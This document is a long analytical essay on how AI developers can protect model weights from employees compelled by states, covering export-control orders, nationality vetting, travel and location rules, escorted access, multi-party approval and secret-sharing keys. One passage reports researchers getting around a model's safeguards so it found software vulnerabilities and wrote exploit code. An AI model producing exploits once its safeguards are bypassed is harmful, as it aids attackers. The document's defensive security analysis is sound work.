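Prosecutors might still decide not to charge the engineer in Wuhan, if she was trapped and reported what happened as soon as she could. But she won't know their decision while the official is waiting for her answer. Fear of prosecution may also keep her silent after she returns, when her employer most needs to know what she disclosed. The employer can promise not to fire her for reporting what she said under pressure, though it cannot promise her immunity from prosecution.

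A written British notice gives her more options because it must allow a reasonable time to comply. Her lawyer could use that time to warn the officials about US export law and ask them to approach the company instead. The company can apply for a US license or find a way to give the officials only what the investigation needs.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer applied the idea of a deemed export to an AI model.

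Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

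On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg saw the letter, and its report appears in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

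According to Just Security, Anthropic also cut off its own foreign employees when it switched the models off. Some of the people best placed to fix the safeguards may therefore have been unable to use the models.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers:

- An export control statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
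- A regulation lets the department require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Neither had ever supported a license requirement for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A customer who sends questions to Fable 5 gets answers but never receives the model. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

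Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued the government because its staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that partly lifted the restriction. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for a few days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5.

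The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around the safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

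The government restricted people by nationality, then lifted the restriction after changes to the model's safeguards and testing. None of the commitments Anthropic published concerns foreign employees, so they did not address any worry officials had that those employees might leak the model. Insurance Journal, carrying another Bloomberg report, says the order coincided with growing concern in Washington about insider threats and the theft of model weights, but does not show that this concern prompted the order.

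The episode has left foreign staff uncertain about future models. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the most capable models, and that the industry had talked them out of it. A government rule on remote access to advanced chips, issued in November 2026, requires overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). The rule concerns computing power, so it does not settle whether a foreign engineer needs a license to use a model.

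### Sorting people by nationality

Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) argues that the company could have limited the damage if it had collected its users' nationality, and that its preference for collecting little personal data left it no choice. This is only partly true, because users can lie about their nationality, and checking millions of passports would create a database that intelligence services would want to steal. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data.

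An employer can sort its own staff by nationality much more easily, because it already checks their right to work and often sponsors their visas. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to work out which of their US staff could keep using a model under a similar order. It is more important for a developer's security team to know whether nationality identifies the people a foreign state could compel.

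US export rules only roughly track a person's exposure to pressure. They define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, or protected person such as a refugee. For deemed exports, the Commerce Department generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a researcher who left China and became Canadian as Canadian. The table shows how these classifications differ from exposure to pressure.

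| Engineer | A foreign person under US export rules? | Who could put pressure on her |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | China, through relatives and visits home; the US, through her visa |
| Chinese citizen in San Francisco with permanent residency | No | China, in the same ways |
| US citizen born in China, with parents in Wuhan | No | China, through her parents and on visits |
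| British citizen working in London | Yes | The UK, through orders and border searches |
| US citizen working in London | No, though sending her controlled technology there is still an export | The UK, in the same ways |

The October 2026 arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, illustrates the gap. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco office. According to Mint, he is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the export rules would not have treated him as a foreign person. He has not stood trial, and the charges do not allege that a state compelled him.

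Nationality rules also treat close allies as foreigners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that the June order showed allied users they could lose a leading model overnight and strengthened European demands for home-grown models. A developer with a research office in London could lose the use of it in the same way.

### Nationality rules, vetting and technology control plans

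A ban on foreign nationals would remove a large part of the industry's workforce. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. The figure overstates how many a ban would affect, because some have become citizens or permanent residents and others are Americans who studied abroad. Just Security also cites a study that found 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

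The developers do not publish the nationalities of their staff. The nearest public figure for Anthropic is 219 approvals for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Hindustan Times cautions that this is not a count of current employees. The figure also leaves out people on other visas and everyone who works abroad.

Some people think the risk justifies tighter hiring rules. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. His percentage expresses his confidence and doesn't prove there is a spy. But he is right that an employee with access to the weights could do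 great damage, and charm is less likely to get an applicant past a simple rule.

Discrimination law limits the restrictions a developer can impose on its own initiative. US immigration law forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Civil rights law also forbids discrimination by national origin, and that protection covers visa holders. A company may deny an employee access to technology that export law requires a license to share with her, but it can't use export law to justify a general preference for Americans.

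If the US government ordered a developer to cut off foreign nationals' access, British staff in its London office could claim that the developer had discriminated against them by complying. The UK's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, and its exceptions cover the requirements of British law, not those of a foreign government. The developer might avoid some of these claims by moving the restricted work to the United States or by basing access on where people are when they log in.

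A developer could vet employees individually, and Just Security recommends matching the checks to what each employee could do with her access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government sanctions lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests of dangerous capabilities would get a closer review. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

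The closer review borrows from US arms export rules, which look at "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing financial ties. This is a better test of exposure to compulsion than a passport, since it would identify an American citizen who visits her parents in Wuhan every spring. It could also become discriminatory if reviewers count every family connection to China against an employee. And it depends on employees telling the truth about their families to a company that may reduce their access as a result.

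California law complicates the checks. An employer that hires an outside investigator must generally tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get her written permission, and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because the person under review should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer who lost her access because of such a recommendation would have no way to correct a mistake in it. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer.

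Vetting can find people whom a state might pressure, but it cannot stop the pressure. An engineer from Ohio with no foreign relatives can still face a password demand at Heathrow. A technology control plan is a company's written procedure for who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance calls for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. For the engineer at Heathrow, the most useful part of the plan is its limits on access. If only the few people who need the model weights can access them, a state gains much less by compelling anyone else, whatever that person's nationality.

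A plan does not remove the need for licenses. Exceptions let nationals of many partner countries receive some controlled technology without a license, but Just Security says no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The company must apply separately for each person, enclose a resume, and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. US policy is to refuse licenses to Chinese nationals for technical data covered by the stricter arms export rules. A developer may therefore have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, but not necessarily from using the model for other work.

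An AI developer also needs different records from a company that only protects stored blueprints, because an employee can ask an internal model a question and receive controlled information that was not in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff ask and what the model answers. These logs could help an engineer who has given officials her login under pressure. If the officials used it to question the model, her lawyer could use the logs to establish what they obtained instead of relying on her memory.

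## Travel rules and limits on access by location

Developers can limit what staff carry across borders and which systems they can open from a particular country. An engineer can't give officials a working login if her employer has disabled it. These limits protect model weights much better than they protect what an engineer remembers.

### Preparing for a trip

Suppose the example engineer flies from London to San Francisco for a week of meetings. She carries her hardware token in the same bag as her usual laptop, which contains two years of research notes, thousands of downloaded emails and a saved key for the server that holds the weights.

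Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends in its *Guidelines for enterprise mobility* (2026) that staff going abroad record the serial numbers of their devices, install updates, remove all data and accounts they don't need, and back up the rest. For countries with a high or extreme risk rating, the employer should create new accounts for staff and lend them devices from a pool reserved for travel.

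An AI developer should probably follow the stricter routine everywhere. Australia is unlikely to give the United States or Britain an extreme risk rating, but border officers in both countries can search a laptop without suspicion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* suggests travel devices for employees attending high-profile events such as global conferences, and those employees could include a junior researcher giving a talk.

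A developer needs enough loan laptops for its busiest travel weeks, because its researchers tend to go to the same conferences at the same time. Imperial College London's *Advice for keeping your data secure when travelling abroad* offers staff loan devices but warns that the service is a pilot with limited capacity.

A clean laptop doesn't help much if the engineer can log in to everything from it. The law firm Steptoe, in advice for Chinese companies whose staff visit the United States, recommends carrying clean devices and opening data remotely after arrival. For the engineer in London, this could work as follows:

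1. Before she leaves for the airport, her company suspends her account and ends every open session. A session left open in a browser can let someone in without a password.
2. She leaves her hardware token in London and takes a loan laptop containing her calendar and a few slides.
3. At the San Francisco office, a colleague who knows her gives her a second token and restores only the access she needs that week.
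4. She returns the token before flying home, and the company suspends her account again.
5. The London office restores her usual access once she is back in the building.

The developer has to suspend a traveling engineer's access before she reaches the departure airport. British police can stop her as she leaves the UK, and Steptoe notes that US officers also search devices at preclearance sites in foreign airports. Dublin has such a site, so US officers could search the devices of an engineer from a developer's Dublin office before she leaves Ireland.

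A traveling engineer's personal phone may be the weakest point in a company's travel rules. If she discusses experiments with colleagues in a messaging app, officers can read those conversations even if her work laptop is empty. The Australian guidelines advise travelers to high-risk countries to leave personal devices at home. Most people will not want to spend a week abroad without their phone, so the company should lend her one for the trip.

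| Measure | What it removes from a border search | What officers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Loan laptop | Old notes, downloaded email, saved keys | Files for the trip; on the way home, anything she downloaded in San Francisco |
| Suspended account | Remote documents and the login to the weights server | Copies already on a device |
| No open sessions | Entry without a password | Any account that is still active, if she knows the password |
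| Token left in London | Accounts that require the token | Accounts that need only a password |
| Loan phone | Old messages with colleagues | Messages from the trip |

An engineer who leaves her devices in London still travels with what she remembers. She knows which training methods worked, which failed, and roughly how large the next model will be. She also knows which colleagues can open the weights, and an official could use that information to decide whom to stop next. British officers can require her to answer their questions, however little she is carrying. Her employer can change a password she remembers to make it useless, but it can't do the same for what she knows about an experiment. The best it can do is avoid telling engineers about projects they don't work on.

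### Lacking access and obstructing a search

British officers can demand only information an engineer has, so an engineer who doesn't know a password is in a very different legal position from one who knows it and hides it. But she must tell the truth about what she has, and saying she has no access when she knows a recovery code is deceiving the officers.

Steptoe warns travelers against hidden volumes, which show different data depending on the password entered. US border agents may interpret their use as a false statement or obstruction, both of which can be serious federal crimes. Suspending an engineer's account involves no such deception, because she can explain exactly what her employer has done.

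A company that prepares every loan laptop in the same way under a written policy will usually have a good explanation for why research notes are missing from one. But if an engineer deletes the notes in the passport queue because she has seen officers searching phones, a prosecutor could argue that she was trying to defeat a search she expected. Once an officer has asked for the laptop, neither she nor anyone at her company should delete anything from it. The company also shouldn't use a trip as an excuse to remove files that an existing investigation may need.

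Wiping a laptop remotely makes sense if a thief has taken it from a hotel room, but it could be a crime if police are examining it at a British port. This makes some standard security advice risky for travelers. The Australian guidelines call for mobile devices that the employer can erase remotely and for emergency wiping procedures. Older advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2010), last updated in March 2024, suggests teaching those procedures to travelers. A developer's travel policy should therefore forbid staff to erase a device that officials are holding until a local lawyer has approved the erasure.

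GitLab's *Travel Safety and Security*, the travel policy of a company that hosts other companies' software code, recommends the travel mode in the password manager 1Password, which removes selected passwords from a device. An engineer who can turn travel mode off herself can regain access to those passwords, and officers can ask her to do so. She is safer if only an administrator in another country can restore them.

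### What a stop can still cost her

US officers may detain a device they can't open, according to the immigration law blog EB-5 Insights. An engineer who doesn't know her laptop's password could lose the laptop, and a foreign visitor might also be refused entry. The company should therefore usually give her the loan laptop's password and withhold only her access to sensitive accounts.

An empty device may also attract attention. *How lawyers are advising Canadians to minimize risk of scrutiny* (Lewis, 2025) quotes a Toronto immigration lawyer who said that telling a client to take a burner phone to the United States is "the stupidest advice" anyone could give. He compared it to turning off the lights before inviting the officer to search. A loan phone with an ordinary calendar, a hotel booking and a note explaining company policy should look less suspicious, though it may not satisfy an officer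 who thinks the traveler is hiding something.

Employers' advice tends to favor cooperation. GitLab recommends that staff comply with a border officer's demand for a password without protesting, then contact the company's security team as soon as they safely can. The UK Ministry of Justice's *General advice on taking equipment abroad* reminds staff that protecting a device is not worth injury or loss of liberty. An AI developer can safely give the same advice only if it has suspended the traveling engineer's important accounts, since otherwise she would be handing over access to them along with her laptop.

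The engineer should also carry the number of a legal contact. Steptoe recommends that she ask to call a lawyer, but warns that US officers may refuse. It also suggests that she type in any password herself, so that officers are less likely to store it. If a request is ambiguous, it suggests that she ask whether it is an order.

Whoever answers the company's emergency line should be able to find a traveling engineer a lawyer but not restore her access. Otherwise officials could make her call and say she urgently needs her account. Prosecutors say a similar request worked for Julien Jin at Zoom.

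### Checking devices after a trip

The engineer should report a search promptly, even if nothing seems wrong with her laptop. Under the Australian guidelines, she should report as soon as possible if she gave foreign officials a password, if she decrypted a device for them, or if they took one out of her sight. She should do the same if a device behaves unusually, if she loses one, or if someone steals one, even if she gets it back. The Australian Signals Directorate advises assuming that any device officials inspected out of her sight may be compromised, because they could have installed software that records what she types.

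When she returns to London, her company should wipe the laptop and cancel any token that left her possession. If she visited a high-risk country, the guidelines also call for resetting the passwords she used on the trip and watching for failed logins. A failed login with an old password could mean that somebody copied it.

Backing up a device before a trip makes a later inspection more informative. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mobile device guidance for high profile travellers* recommends comparing a suspicious device with a backup to look for signs of malicious activity. Even a careful comparison of software can miss a change to the hardware, so the developer should keep any device it still suspects away from the model weights. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that scrapping devices is expensive and suggests moving doubtful ones to less sensitive work.

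### Blocking access from some countries

A developer can also program its systems to block sensitive requests from certain places. This would help the engineer whom Chinese officials have barred from leaving Wuhan. Her login would automatically fail from her parents' apartment, so her manager would not have to decide whether to let her work from there.

The simplest block estimates the country from a connection's network address. A virtual private network can easily defeat it by making a laptop in Beijing appear to be in Frankfurt. A developer can strengthen the block by accepting only laptops it manages, or by allowing access to the weights only from machines inside a particular building, in which case officials would need someone in that building.

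A helpful colleague could get someone around a location block. A colleague allegedly suggested a workaround to Jin that used a machine in the United States, so Zoom's servers would have received an American connection. A location block therefore needs a second rule that forbids staff to lend a machine to anyone in a blocked location or run commands for them.

Blocking connections by country also doesn't work where the developer needs staff. OpenAI has a research hub in London, so it can hardly refuse all connections from Britain. It could refuse requests from London to read the raw weights while letting researchers there run experiments on the model. British officials who used an engineer's login could then query the model but not copy it.

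### GitLab's residence rule

Some companies have considered restricting jobs by where people live. In mid-October 2019, GitLab's executives decided to stop hiring residents of China and Russia for roles with access to customer data. Tesio, in *Support Engineer Job family country-of-residence block*, copied the internal announcement to an Italian mailing list. The restriction covered support engineers, some infrastructure engineers and parts of the security team, who also could not move to either country and keep the same job. GitLab said that several large customers had raised concerns and that such rules were becoming common in the industry.

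GitLab chose a country-based hiring block partly because it had no technical way to limit access through permissions. It also worried that limiting permissions would create a "second class of citizens" on its teams who could not do their whole job. Its executives thought the block was more humane, especially since it affected no current employee. GitLab's *WIP*, a separate draft, proposed restricting the countries from which staff could reach production data, but it carried a note that no policy confirmed this yet.

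Candice Ciresi, GitLab's director of risk and global compliance, raised the strongest internal objection. According to Business Insider, she found it contradictory to accept any customer the law allowed while restricting employees because of a perceived political climate. She then resigned, accusing the company of "discriminatory and retaliatory behavior". GitLab hid her resignation message from the public discussion, saying people had already threatened its employees there and that it didn't want to inflame matters.

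On November 12, GitLab (2019) described the rule as a proposal that it had not implemented. It stressed that no security incident had prompted the discussion, and that the rule concerned residence, not nationality. Under the rule, a Chinese citizen living in Dublin could have taken one of the jobs.

It is unclear whether GitLab ever adopted the rule. GitLab's current hiring page, *Employment Solutions*, says that some roles may have location requirements and lists 17 countries where GitLab employs people through its own companies. Neither China nor Russia is among them. GitLab's travel policy now forbids staff from working from, or taking company devices to, Russia, Belarus and places under a US embargo. The policy gives trade restrictions as the reason and doesn't name China.

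An employee's residence is a better guide than her nationality to which state can ordinarily search her home, but it does not show where she travels or where her parents live. A Chinese citizen living in Dublin could visit Wuhan every spring, so a company with a residence rule would still need a travel rule.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade without giving them direct access. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for the engineers. The news organization ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

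An engineer in China opened a repair request, and an escort in the United States accepted it and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers in China.

The arrangement protected against the forced handover of passwords. A Chinese official who made an engineer surrender every password she had would not have obtained a login to the Pentagon's cloud. But he could have told her which commands to send, and someone with a clearance would have entered them.

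The escort was supposed to stop harmful commands but often lacked the knowledge to recognize them. The contractor advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed particular technical skills only as desirable. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have "no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. In his view, an escort provided "a recording and a witness".

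Microsoft replied that its escorts received training, that an American employee reviewed requests, and that automated checks looked for flaws in code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, also cited its logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica reported no attack through the escort system but said it was hard to know whether one had happened.

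These safeguards are more convincing against damage to a server than against data theft. One escort was sure that malicious code would be caught eventually, but didn't know whether it would be caught before it did damage. A company can use its logs to repair a server afterward, but it can't get back a stolen copy of its model weights. An AI developer that used escorts would have the same problem if a researcher abroad sent a long training script to a junior colleague in California who could confirm that the script ran but couldn't tell what else it did.

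That July, Microsoft announced it would stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud, as Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reported. Microsoft had said it disclosed the escorts to the government, but a security plan obtained by ProPublica mentioned neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other parts of the government. It would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work.

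In September 2025, the Defense Department barred cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems, ProPublica reported. Engineers from countries the department does not consider adversaries may still work under escort, but the escort must now be technically qualified in the system involved. Companies must also log the identities and countries of origin of the engineer and the escort, as well as every command and changed setting. Federal guidelines for maintenance work inside government offices already called for a qualified escort.

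### What the limits cost

Qualified supervisors are expensive because anyone who can check an expert's work could usually do that work. Defense officials once suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the service prohibitively expensive.

Limiting access by location would first cause problems for an AI developer at night. When it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco, it is 11 a.m. in London, so an engineer there can fix a broken server during the working day. If only staff in the United States may access the servers that hold the model weights, one of them has to be available at all hours. Covering all 168 hours in a week with people who each work 40 takes more than four people for each specialty, even before allowing for holidays and illness. The company could let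 London staff restart a server without letting them read its files, which would solve many of the ordinary problems.

Travel rules are less burdensome but affect some staff more than others. An engineer can visit family in Ohio without losing access, while a colleague visiting her parents in Wuhan loses it for the whole trip. If her manager counts that time against her, she may stop telling the company where she goes. A developer could reduce the unfairness by suspending access to model weights whenever anyone takes a holiday, at home or abroad. Few people need that access on holiday, and nobody would have to explain where their parents live.

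## Requiring several people to approve access, and splitting keys between countries

Travel rules offer little protection where an engineer normally works, because she needs access there. If British officials compel the example engineer in London on a normal workday, her account will be active and she will have her hardware token with her. A developer can still make sure that she needs other people's help to open the model weights.

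With multi-party authorization, the computer system blocks a sensitive action until two or more people approve it. Split key custody divides a cryptographic key among several holders, and a set number of them must act together to use it. An administrator who controls the approval software may be able to bypass an approval, but no one can use a split key without the required number of pieces.

### From a request to a logged release

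Suppose the engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a new data center. With multi-party authorization, the job could go like this:

1. She submits a request that names the file, the destination, the reason and the time she needs, and confirms it with her hardware token.
2. The system sends the request to colleagues who are allowed to approve it. She cannot approve it herself.
3. A colleague checks that the job is real and approves it with his own token.
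4. The system gives her a temporary credential that works only for this copy and expires after, say, two hours.
5. The system records the request, the approval and the transfer in a log that neither of them can edit, and notifies the security team.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar process, in which an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic's earlier *Frontier Model Security* set out the principle that nobody should have persistent access to critical systems.

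RAND asks for more at SL3, the third of its five security levels, which is meant to withstand insiders and criminal groups. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires several people's approval each time, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. RAND also requires that nobody can get around the approvals, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. Officials who compel an administrator with such a bypass don't need anyone else's approval. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

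Anthropic does not claim that these protections would withstand a state that compels an employee. They are part of its ASL-3 safety level, which puts "state-compromised insiders" out of scope. ASL-3 also excludes insiders who can request temporary access to the systems that process weights, a description that fits the example engineer well. The approval rule would still hinder her, but Anthropic did not design it for her situation.

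Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, sets a goal for January 2027 of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. Such a search might flag a request for weights that fits no current project, even if a colleague had approved it.

### How a colleague's question can expose a secret order

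An engineer who must keep a legal order secret still has to give a reason when she requests access, but she can't give the real one. If she writes "data center migration", her colleague may remember that the migration finished in May. If she tells him she can't explain, he should refuse, and he breaches no secrecy duty by doing so because he doesn't know about the order. His refusal is logged, and the security team can suspend her access without learning why she asked.

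The agency could let her tell the colleague about the order. But then another person knows, and if he works in California, British officials have little power to stop him from refusing or calling the company's lawyers. An approver in the same London office is much less useful, because officials can visit both of them on the same afternoon. Access to weights should therefore require an approver in another country.

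More often, the safeguard fails because an honest colleague approves too easily, as Julien Jin's colleague at Zoom allegedly did when Jin asked for his access back. Someone who gets thirty requests a day will soon stop reading them. Approvers should look for evidence from someone other than the requester, such as a work order from the data center team, and should get few enough requests to check each one.

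Delaying approval also helps. At SL4, the level aimed at most state hacking operations, RAND wants at least 24 hours to pass before anyone can approve a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. It also gives a compelled engineer time to see a lawyer and her colleagues time to ask questions.

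Officials could avoid suspicion by waiting until the engineer has a genuine need to copy the weights. Her colleagues would approve the request, and officials could then use the session once it opened. The developer therefore has to restrict the session as well as the person, by fixing where the data can go and limiting how fast it can leave. Anthropic introduced early limits on outgoing data in 2025 and expects to tighten them until an attacker would have great difficulty removing anything as large as a set of weights before somebody noticed.

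### Splitting a key so that any three of five holders can recover it

A developer can encrypt its stored weights and divide the decryption key among several holders, so that even the storage administrator cannot decrypt them alone. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It encodes the key in a curve and gives each holder one point on it.

A small example uses only the numbers from 0 to 16. Every result is the remainder after division by 17, known as the modulus, so 25 becomes 8. Suppose the secret key is 13 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks two more numbers at random, here 10 and 2, and writes:

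f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0. Each holder gets the value at a different point.

| Holder (x) | 13 + 10x + 2x² | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

The formula contains three numbers that the holders don't know, so three points are enough to work them out. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the algebra comes down to multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

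3·8 − 3·7 + 10 = 13

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10·10 − 15·0 + 6·11 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they don't need to be kept secret.

Two shares reveal nothing about the key. Officials who have compelled holders 1 and 2 can calculate that the secret is 3·8 − 3·7 plus the third share, which is 3 plus the third share. But the third share could be any of the 17 numbers, and each one gives a different secret. A real system uses a modulus with more than 70 digits, so officials cannot try every possibility.

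The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, which is useful if one of them reports that she gave hers up. They add to their shares the values of a second random curve that equals 0 at x = 0, such as 5x + x². The first three shares become 14, 4 and 0, and the same multipliers still give the secret, since 3·14 − 3·4 + 0 = 30, which leaves 13 when divided by 17. Holder 1's old share doesn't work with the new ones, because 3·8 − 3·4 + 0 = 12. If the holders replace their shares in June and delete the old ones, officials who compelled one holder in March and two more in September can't recover the key.

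### Signing without putting the key together

Recovering a key this way puts the whole key on one computer. Officials who control that computer for a minute can copy the key and use it from then on without the holders.

Threshold signing avoids this problem. The server that stores the weights releases them only when it receives an instruction with a valid digital signature. The holders produce the signature jointly, and none of them ever has the complete signing key.

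In the small example, suppose that signing an instruction meant multiplying the key by 2. Someone with the whole key would get 26, which becomes 9. Instead, holders 1, 2 and 3 each double their own share, which gives 16, 14 and 3, and send in only those results. The usual multipliers then give the same answer, 3·16 − 3·14 + 3 = 9, without anyone using the key itself, 13.

In this toy version, anyone could work backward from 9 to the key. Real schemes prevent that by mixing a new random number into every signature, and no group smaller than the threshold knows that number either. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) tested one such scheme, in which the participants also generate the key jointly, so it never exists in one place, even at the start. The scheme became impractical beyond about 32 participants, because everyone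 has to exchange data with everyone else. A developer with five key holders would be well below that limit.

Each holder should keep her share in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without revealing it. HSMs also protect a key that the internet's naming system depends on. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), those devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. A developer's holders would need some kind of connection to sign from different countries, so their devices would be somewhat more exposed.

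An engineer whose share is held in an HSM can be pressured into helping to sign something, but she can't give officials the share itself. They would need her or her device for every signature, and her colleagues could exclude that device as soon as they became suspicious. In Britain, a share used only to sign instructions is also more likely to qualify for section 49's exemption for signature keys than an ordinary login token is.

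Threshold signing does not protect the decryption key, which is stored in another HSM next to the weights. A state that can seize the data center can also seize that HSM and try to break its protections.

At SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, RAND calls for an irrecoverable key policy. If someone loses a password or security key that protects the weights, the data cannot be recovered. The policy rules out spare keys because a state could bypass the keyholders by, for example, searching the legal department's safe for a spare. Splitting the key reduces the risk of permanent loss. If any three of five shares can open the weights, the developer can lose two and still have access.

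### How many holders each state may reach

If a developer divides a key among five people in one building, a state can compel all five in one visit. The developer has to spread the holders across countries, and how widely depends on how many people hold parts of the key and how many of them are needed to use it.

If a key has *n* holders and *t* of them must act together to use it, a state that can compel *t* holders can use the key. A state that can compel *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block its use, because only *t* − 1 are left. So no state should be able to compel either number of holders. If three of five holders must act together, both numbers are three, so each state should be able to compel two holders at most.

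| Holders | Needed to use the key | Needed to block it | Most that one state may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Raising the threshold makes a key harder for a state to use but easier to block. If four of five holders must approve instead of three, the state needs one more holder to use the key and one fewer to block it. A developer that cares much more about theft than about temporarily losing access could accept that. The rule is easiest to satisfy when the threshold is just over half the holders.

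A state can reach people who live there, its own citizens abroad, and anyone who is visiting. Suppose a developer chooses these five holders:

| Holder | Lives in | Citizen of | States that can reach the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco | United States | United States |
| 2 | San Francisco | India | United States, India |
| 3 | London | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| 4 | Zurich | United States | Switzerland, United States |
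| 5 | Tokyo | Japan | Japan |

By residence, the arrangement looks fine, because the United States has only two of the holders. But holder 4 is an American citizen whom a US court can subpoena in Zurich. That makes three, and the developer should replace her with somebody who isn't American. (It should also count states where a holder has close family. A subpoena is weaker than detention, but the developer is choosing these people in advance and can afford to be strict.)

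Suppose the developer has replaced that holder, and holder 3 flies from London to San Francisco for a conference. If she brings her device, the United States again has three holders within reach. If she leaves it at home, as she should, nobody can use her share that week, and only four holders are available. The United States can then block the key by stopping the two holders within its reach. The developer could appoint more holders or accept a small risk of losing access for a week, but it should not let her carry her device.

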